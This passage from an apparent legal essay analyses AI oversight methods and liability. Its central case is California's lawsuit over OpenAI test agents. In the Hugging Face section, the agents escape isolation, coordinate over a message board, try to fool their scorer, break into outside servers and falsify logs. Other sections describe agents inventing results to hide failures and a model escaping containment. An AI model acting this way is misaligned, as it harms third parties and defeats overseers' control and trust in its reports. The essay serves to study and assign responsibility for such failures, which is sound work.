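The percentages are much weaker evidence about oversight outside the games. The planted flaws were often obvious to people, the models were deceptive because researchers had told them to be, and escaping in a story is different from escaping a real computer system. Engels and colleagues also measured only single stages and calculated the rest. A claimant's lawyer could not use the 9.4 per cent figure as the catch rate of a hospital's doctors, whose system has not been told to deceive them. The lesson for the hospital is that oversight tends to succeed less often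 as the overseen system improves, so a check that worked on last year's version needs testing again on this year's.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The gap in ability doesn't matter when an ordinary computer program can check the answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. It is 17 million lines long and would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

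Nobody had to. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent tools.
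4. The proof is valid, according to several checking programs that different people wrote in different programming languages.

Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions a proof can take for granted. This matters because anyone who can add their own axiom can "prove" anything. All 175,187 files compiled, and one of the independent checkers accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

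Computers did nearly all of this, but only people could do the first check. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of a certain function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If the formal statement had excluded too many zeros, the computer would have accepted a valid proof of a weaker theorem. Experts had been able to examine the statement before anyone had a proof to defend, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal version in Mathlib.

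Alpöge's release also proved related results about a wider family of functions, using its own formal statements of those results. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause. In two of them, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would let in real zeros that lie off the line and make the statement false. People therefore had to read about twenty lines very carefully, which is much more reasonable to ask of an overseer than reading 17 million.

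Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model without this kind of check, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours. That is a small share, but it includes only errors found within a day. A tired reader can easily miss a mistake in a long argument, whereas Lean rejects any step that does not follow.

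Software sometimes has the same advantage. Engineers have proved important properties of an operating system's core and of compilers, which translate code for a machine to run. A hospital could ask for a proof that its drug-dispensing software never exceeds a patient's dose limit. It would still have to check that the limit was right, and the proof would not stop the software from dispensing the wrong drug. Lean cannot help the doctor with the scan, because no one can write a theorem stating that a patient has no cancer.

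### Handing over part of the check

Even when a task has no theorem to prove, a conventional program can do the logical part of checking it. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel room from 15 March. An AI judge extracts facts such as the prices and dates. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, then confirms that the $750 total is within the budget but finds that the hotel starts a day early. An AI model reading the whole record might overlook this.

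Across seven agent models, the method was on average 16.6 per cent more accurate than an AI model judging alone. The biggest gains were on tasks where agents might invent results to hide a failure. On these tasks, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) was over 90 per cent accurate in judging agents about ten times its size, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for ordinary AI judges.

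For these figures, Zhou and colleagues treated the majority vote of three leading AI models as the right answer, so an error the models shared would have counted as correct. Most of the method's remaining mistakes arose when the AI judge misread a fact or misunderstood what the user wanted. The solver's logic is exact, but it can only work with the facts and rules it receives, much as Lean can only check the statement people have written.

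### Keeping errors below a chosen rate

An overseer that cannot find every error may still be able to limit how often errors happen. In the method that Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose, a strong agent offers several possible actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing or passing the case to a person. Weaker overseers score each action. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the default. If U is the agent's own rating of an action, the method picks the one with the highest value of

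U − λ × penalty.

The number λ sets how cautious the method is, and it changes after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here α is the rate of harm the overseer is willing to accept and η is the size of each adjustment. The loss is 1 if the action turns out to be harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose α is 0.05 and η is 0.3. A harmful action raises λ by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. If more than one action in 20 is harmful, λ keeps rising until the agent falls back on the default more often.

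Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. For each problem, an agent wrote three patches of increasing thoroughness, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed each patch, seeing only the patch and four other files.

| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
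|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| The method, with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| The method, with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the simplest | 0% | 12.0% |

With a 5 per cent target, the method met the target almost exactly but solved only slightly more problems than the simplest patches did. The loss is smaller than the first row suggests, because some of the problems counted there were solved by patches with a planted flaw. But if weak overseers can hardly tell harmful actions from safe ones, the method can limit harm only by giving up much of the strong system's benefit.

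The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each action did harm, and a hospital may not find out about a missed tumour for eight months. Overman and Bayati show that a delay can raise the guaranteed limit on the error rate by up to the number of decisions made during the delay, divided by the number made so far. A hospital with 10,000 scans a year makes about 6,700 decisions in eight months. After three years and 30,000 scans, the guarantee would still allow an error rate 22 percentage points above the target. The actual rate could be much lower, but the guarantee wouldn't prove it. Overman and Bayati add that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it becomes more cautious only after harm occurs.

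### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Several of these methods use more than one AI system, and dividing the work can weaken the checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

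The agents had to find at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the agents needed to find at least 27. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

With some models, teams of agents built much less safe software than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases found was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points. Testing a model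 by itself, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave on another task.

Agents in the sepsis teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did. They also noticed fewer of the patients it would harm, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. Each agent finished the part it had been given and left the safety of the whole system to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility in people. This explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

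Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The study used only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

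A deployer could easily make the same mistake by assigning an AI reviewer to each part of a task and counting each one as another safeguard. Adding reviewers may catch very little if nobody is responsible for testing the whole. Copies of one model also tend to share its errors, which is another reason not to count them separately.

### When a careful overseer must use a method

A court deciding whether an overseer should have used a method would have to consider how much the method costs, how good the evidence for it is, and whether the overseer can get it. Publication alone does not create a legal duty to use a method, but after *The T.J. Hooper*, an overseer cannot wait until the rest of its industry has adopted it.

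| Method | Main cost | Evidence | Available to a deployer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI critique | Running a second model on each answer | Helped in three of five pairings, on code and logic | Yes |
| Computer-checked proof | Writing and examining the formal statement | Conclusive for whatever the statement covers | For mathematics and some software |
| Error-rate limit | Much of the system's benefit | A mathematical guarantee and tests in a few simulated settings | Only with a safe default and fast feedback |
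| A safety lead for AI teams | A little extra work by the agents | Closed most of the gap on most Claude models | Yes |
| Training on weaker labels | Retraining the model | Shows that a model can surpass its teacher | No, only to developers |

Using a critic is probably closest to becoming a duty for software companies. Suppose AI agents propose 10,000 code changes a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. If a critic lowers the share of wrong changes that reviewers accept by eight percentage points, which is within the range Elasky and colleagues found, reviewers will stop another 80. If each would have cost $500 to repair, the critic saves $40,000 a year. At 20 cents a critique, it costs $2,000. Even if it worked only a tenth as well, it would save $4,000, which is still more than it costs.

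The same argument is much weaker for the hospital, because nobody has shown that a critic helps doctors judge scans that look normal to them. I don't think a court should find the hospital careless merely for not using one yet. But a careful hospital would at least test a critic on a few thousand old scans whose outcomes it already knows, which would cost little. If the critic caught a third of the system's errors with few false alarms, the hospital would have a hard time justifying not using it.

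The case for a duty to check is even stronger when a computer can check the whole answer. If a company accepts an AI system's proof without running a half-hour computer check, it has little excuse if the proof turns out to be wrong. A person would also need to examine the formal statement, and the company should budget for that as part of the check.

Developers will usually have to act sooner than deployers, because they learn about the research earlier and can use methods that require retraining a model. Their own studies may also count against them. Two Anthropic employees co-wrote *Aligning AI Teams*. If the company sold a team of agents for hospital work without making any agent responsible for safety, it could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the result.

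## California's case against OpenAI

A court in San Francisco may soon have to decide how carefully a developer must oversee AI agents that can find security flaws it does not know about. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, so it was both developer and overseer.

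### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' actual abilities, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another.

The isolation failed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents came to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

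Many of the exercises appear to have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed came from that group. The agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. It made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in.

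The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Hugging Face found that the agents had also reached five customer datasets.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions. The records were so long that the researchers relied on AI models to read much of them, though they describe those models as often unreliable. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records. In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI states that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because an overseer who cannot watch 1,200 agents depends on the logs.

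The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the text, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond the removals noted in the text. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence of whether OpenAI was careful.

### Nuisance and unfair competition

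California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta does not accuse the company of negligence.

A public nuisance interferes with a right that a whole community shares, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. The California Supreme Court requires the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Whether it is unreasonable depends largely on whether the harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct. Testing a model's capabilities before release has obvious value, but OpenAI's care is still relevant because a court would find a dangerous test much easier to justify if the developer had contained it well. The state will also have to show that the danger is to the public, not just to Hugging Face.

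The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts have used several standards for unfairness, one of which weighs the harm against the defendant's reasons, so careless oversight could also count as unfair. For the fraud claim, the state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. If that was untrue, the state could win on this claim without proving that better oversight was possible.

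A negligence claim would have suited the state less because the main victim was Hugging Face. Hugging Face could sue for negligence itself, but California courts rarely award negligence damages for purely financial losses. The state's two claims also allow a judge to order changes before anyone else suffers harm.

Those orders probably matter more than the fines. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a very small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total would be much larger if the court counted a violation for each customer who received a misleading assurance. The state also wants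 OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices.

Florida, by contrast, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users. It filed the suit on 1 June 2026, before the attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the claims. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, alleges that the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside it. A duty of care to ChatGPT's users is easier to establish than one to a stranger whose servers a test agent targets. If strict liability applies, Florida would not need to prove carelessness.

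California's case is at its earliest stage. Defendants there normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI may not formally answer before mid-December. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

### What the state alleges

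The California Attorney General makes five main allegations about oversight:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, and kept going despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
- It realised that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.
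- It did not follow its own internal policies.
- It has lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua adds that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

No court has tested any of this. The second allegation has the most support, because much of it matches the chronology in OpenAI's own technical report:

| Date | What happened |
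|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service |
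| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to connect their agents with the attack |

OpenAI and the state give different accounts of how the company found out who was responsible. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI says its own alert on 19 July led to the discovery, after which it told Hugging Face. Even by OpenAI's account, eight days passed between the first break-in and the alert, and nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was under way.

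### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

Some evidence supports the factual part of this reply. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

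The reply is weak as an argument from custom, though. Custom here means the precautions that an industry usually takes, and Pusateri was describing a common problem. OpenAI would need evidence that other careful developers also ran such tests without live monitoring, or resumed them two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Even then, a court could find the whole industry careless under *The T.J. Hooper*. The reply may also help the state, because an escape is easy to foresee if every lab knows that agents under test may escape.

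Pusateri's argument is stronger if he means the problem is too hard for anyone. When several rich companies with expert staff all fail at something, reasonable care may not be enough to prevent the failure. But companies can also all fail at something easy, so a court would have to look at how each one failed.

### Ability or ordinary attention

The table classifies each alleged failure by whether ordinary attention would have been enough to avoid it or OpenAI would have had to match its agents' ability.

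| Alleged failure | What avoiding it would have taken | Ability or attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed test environment | Finding unknown software flaws before the agents did, or cutting off the routes to the internet | Ability for the flaws, attention for the routes |
| Missed warning signs | Passing on what staff saw in May and acting on the June alert | Attention |
| Late discovery | Running monitors that the company already had | Mostly attention |
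| Internal policies not followed | Following them | Attention, if they were practicable |
| More than 80 losses of control | Depends on the details of each | Unclear |

The agents escaped through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the software knew about. To find them first, OpenAI's staff would have needed about as much skill as the agents, and reasonable care does not require more than any human overseer could do. But the staff could have seen that the service was a possible way out without knowing about a particular flaw, because the agents could reach it and it was connected to the internet. Disconnecting it would have taken no skill at hacking, though it would have been inconvenient because some tests needed software from outside.

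The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend than the original design. OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it found, and the agents' first few attempts to get out of the rebuilt service failed, but they got out within two days of its coming online. By then OpenAI had already seen agents find flaws that its own experts had missed, so it had good reason to expect them to find more. An overseer can draw that conclusion without being able to find any flaws itself, just as the nurses in *Darling* could see that a treatment was failing.

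Monitoring is a similar case. OpenAI has AI systems that read models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, and flag misconduct. Before the attack, these systems monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. Because the tests measure how well a model can hack, it makes sense to switch off safeguards that block hacking. But a monitor that only alerts staff would not spoil the measurement, so the tests' purpose doesn't explain its absence. OpenAI's use of monitors elsewhere also shows that they were practical, much as the one tug line with radios did for radios in 1928.

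OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved them using what it learned from the attack, so the July version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

OpenAI can reply that all this is easier to see in hindsight. A research company's staff see odd behaviour every day, most of it harmless, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. A court has to judge them by what they knew or should have known at the time. But one of OpenAI's own teams had seen agents on the message board and on the internet six weeks before the attack, and its report never reached the people deciding whether to restart. A reporting system is meant to prevent such failures, and overseers can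 organise one without being more intelligent than the agents.

If the allegations are true, most of what went wrong did not depend on the agents being more capable than their overseers. OpenAI's best excuse, that nobody could have found the hidden flaws, applies to only part of the first row in the table.

The public part of the state's case does not yet show which policies OpenAI broke or what happened in each of the 80 incidents. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have used a narrower definition when it disclosed 27. It is also unclear whether stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the attack. If staff had paused for two days, fixed what they could see and restarted, as they did in July, the agents might have escaped anyway. A longer pause to investigate the message board would have been more likely to prevent the attack. Emails and testimony could show what the staff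 on duty understood on 27 June, but so far nearly all the evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI or from the state suing it.

### The safeguards OpenAI added later

In August OpenAI began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was correct, so a rule like this would probably have stopped the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

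Despite those changes, another research model escaped its restricted environment on 20 September, and OpenAI paused training, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described new offline environments and an exercise in which the company had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after the lawsuit, adds that the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

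An overseer that cannot find hidden flaws in the containment can have a more capable model attack it to find them. If OpenAI's models could have done this work in June, then even the failure to find the flaws begins to look partly like a lack of attention rather than ability. The method has limits, because the next model may find a route that the last one missed, and an untrustworthy model might not report everything it finds.

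The state cannot simply argue that OpenAI should have done in June what it did in October, because section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars the use of later repairs to prove "negligence or culpable conduct" in connection with an event. Without such a rule, a company might put off making its systems safer for fear of appearing to admit fault. It is unclear how far "culpable conduct" extends to claims of nuisance and unfair competition, so the parties may argue about that first.

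The rule also has limits that help the state. It covers only measures taken after the event, and OpenAI made its repairs of 5 and 6 July before the attack on Hugging Face, so Bonta can cite them as evidence of what the company already knew. If OpenAI argues that an offline environment was impracticable, he can answer that it built one within about three months. Many American courts apply such rules to repairs but not to the investigations that lead to them, so OpenAI's two August reports could be important. In the technical report, the company wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

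OpenAI may want the judge to hear about the repairs anyway, because its best argument against a court order is that it has already fixed the problem. If it makes that argument, the state can point to the escape on 20 September.

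## When no available precaution is good enough

OpenAI could have avoided most of the failures California alleges with ordinary attention. Other overseers may watch their systems closely, act on every warning and buy every check worth its cost, but their systems will still hurt people. In the example used to explain the Hand formula, a careful deployer still had thirty serious errors a year. The people harmed by those errors have a negligence claim only if it was careless to use the system at all. Otherwise, they depend on the law making someone pay without fault.

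### The argument from impossibility

The argument for excusing the overseer is short:

1. Nobody has to do the impossible.
2. Checking this system fully is impossible.
3. So failing to check it fully is no fault.

The conclusion follows, but it excuses less than it seems to, because it covers only errors that no worthwhile check would have caught.

It also covers only the moment of checking. Somebody decided to start using the system and keeps deciding to use it, and those decisions can be careless even if nothing could be done later. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a driver had an epileptic seizure at the wheel, and his car killed four children. He could not have steered while unconscious, but New York's highest court still let a charge of criminal negligence go ahead because he knew he was prone to seizures and had chosen to drive alone. The doctor who studied the scan and saw nothing is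 like the driver during the seizure, but the hospital chose to use the system, as the driver chose to drive.

### Taking on a job one cannot do

The Roman jurist Gaius thought a mule driver was liable if he was too weak to hold back his mules and they ran someone down, because people should not take on a task if they know, or ought to know, that their weakness will endanger others. Under a similar American rule, section 299 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an act may be negligent if the person doing it lacks the skill that a reasonable person would recognise as necessary to keep the risk reasonable.

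An overseer who is less able than the system is at fault under the rule only if the missing skill is needed to make the risk reasonable. Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors in reading 10,000 scans, and doctors working alone would make 250. The hospital's patients are safer with the system even if the doctors catch none of its errors, so the risk can be reasonable without that skill. But suppose a company lets an AI agent move customers' money, and the risk is acceptable only if an employee can spot and stop bad transfers. If no employee can, the company is in a similar position to the mule driver.

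Some scholars doubt that courts would examine the decision to use a system at all. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or whether a smaller car would have been enough. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether they used established safety methods but not whether they should have built the system. In a later manuscript, Weil argues that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on dangerous behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution.

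Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes and rejects that passage. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a lack of care, and courts have reasoned this way before. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. She lost her case because balls so rarely went that far, but Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played there without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". He also thought the difficulty of preventing the risk was irrelevant. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

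Ramakrishnan adds that society accepts people driving for pleasure but does not accept companies releasing dangerous AI with the excuse that nobody could make it safe. A developer who made this argument to a jury might face punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence, as the developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

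This reply is convincing when a system does more harm than good, but it does not help the patient with the missed tumour, because the hospital had good reason to use a system that makes fewer errors than its doctors. Liability without fault is the remaining possibility for such a patient.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the owners of a Lancashire mill hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The mill owners had not known about the shafts and had employed competent people, which was enough to protect the landlord from liability in *Haseldine*, but they still had to pay. The House of Lords held that people who bring something onto their land for a "non-natural" use,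 and know that it is likely to do harm if it escapes, keep it there at their own risk.

English courts have since narrowed the rule, and it no longer covers personal injury. American courts developed it into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The older test, which Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, reproduces, was a list of factors that included whether reasonable care could remove the risk and whether the place was suitable. The Restatement (Third) of Torts replaced the list with two conditions and dropped the activity's value to society as a factor, as Simmons (2009) explains. Under section 20, as Lewis & Clark Law School's course notes set it out, an activity is abnormally dangerous if:

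- it creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm that remains highly significant "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and
- it "is not one of common usage".

The risk condition seems to fit systems more capable than their overseers well. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting, where debris may land somewhere unexpected no matter how careful the crew is. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues for strict liability partly because AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do.

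But not knowing what a system can do is different from knowing that it creates a highly significant risk. Section 20 also covers only some of the harm people fear from AI. Physical harm means injury to people or damage to tangible property, so the taking of data from Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably not count. The words "by all actors" also exclude much deliberate misuse, since a criminal who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking reasonable care. The Restatement's commentary treats guns the same way, attributing the danger to their improper use rather than their sale. That leaves the risk that a model will injure people, on its own initiative or by mistake, even though everyone involved is careful. Weil accepts that this is the disputed condition.

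Weil considers the common-usage condition clearly met, at least for now, because so few companies have the computing power to train and deploy the most advanced models. This argument is persuasive for training but weaker for deployment, because the Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity as common even if one company does all of it, since the wires run everywhere. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers catch up, which would take them outside section 20 just as more people became exposed to them. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that the law should drop this condition because it exempts every common dangerous activity, even though strict liability could reduce the harm from those accidents too.

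The hospital meets neither condition. Reading scans is an everyday activity, and the system lowers the risk to patients.

Even to hold developers strictly liable, a court would have to extend existing law. Judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and they usually refuse to apply strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object after it has been sold. Legislators could make the change by statute. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous. Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly. The bill's definition of a high-capability model excludes single-task systems, so a tool that only reads scans would probably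 not be covered.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the victim still has to prove that the system caused the injury, but the court does not have to decide whether a careful overseer would have caught the mistake. A chapter in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability* suggests that strict liability is useful where nobody can say how to do something properly, since perhaps it should not be done.

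Weil also argues that strict liability works when people disagree about the danger. A regulator has to decide in advance how risky a system is, whereas a developer who must pay for all the harm has reason to find out, and knows more about the system than any regulator. A developer who expects little harm can go ahead, and will pay little if it is right. This matters most for bystanders, who cannot protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere.

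Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, is a narrower version. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. To make the developer pay, the victims would only have to show that a human who acted this way would be liable, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen the conduct. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* notes that the bill protects only people who were not using the system.

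The bill works better for an agent that commits fraud than for a system that misses a tumour. A radiologist would not be liable for missing a sign that humans cannot see, so the developer would not be liable when the system misses it.

### The case against it

The main objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their systems cause but receive only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer is liable whenever someone misuses the answer, it has reason to make the model refuse far more often than is good for people. Shavell and Weil would solve this with subsidies for useful AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular kind of answer, because the developer would receive the subsidy either way and refusing would still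 remove the liability.

A liability rule that applied only to AI could also lead hospitals to choose the worse reader. Take the system that makes 100 serious errors a year and the doctors who would make 250, and suppose each error costs a patient $50,000. If the hospital had to pay for every AI error, it would pay $5 million a year in damages with the system. If it had to pay for doctors' errors only when they were careless, and one error in five was, it would pay 50 × $50,000 = $2.5 million with the doctors. The hospital would save $2.5 million a year by using the doctors, even though they would harm 150 more patients.

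Small developers also object that a large company can absorb a bad year or set aside money for claims, while a start-up may fail after one lawsuit and may not find an insurer willing to cover a risk that nobody can measure. Weil answers that strict liability is at least simple, because developers don't have to follow a different list of precautions in each state. This lowers legal fees but doesn't reduce the damages a company owes if it loses. However, a company too small to pay for the great harm its system could cause is a poor choice to run that system.

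*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that broad liability could halt software innovation, and proposes letting AI companies and their customers divide most risks by contract. AI systems would negotiate the terms, which would be harsher for a hospital than for a florist. The contracts could promise compensation to bystanders, who would have no say in the amount.

Large companies can also cause more harm than their assets could cover. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns of the table follow from those figures.

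| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Average harm to everyone | Average loss to the developer if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society would want the comprehensive measures, which cost $190 million more than the basic ones and avoid $1.8 billion of harm on average. A developer under strict liability would stop at the basic ones, because it cannot lose more than $5 billion. Moving to the advanced measures would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million.

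Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better because extra care might free the developer from liability altogether. If a court accepted the advanced measures as reasonable, they would save the developer the full $50 million for an extra $40 million. But the comprehensive measures would cost an extra $190 million to save the same $50 million, so if a court correctly insisted on them, the developer would take only the basic measures. Neither rule therefore gives this developer enough reason to take the care that society needs, and a legislature that wants the comprehensive measures will have to require them before anything goes wrong.

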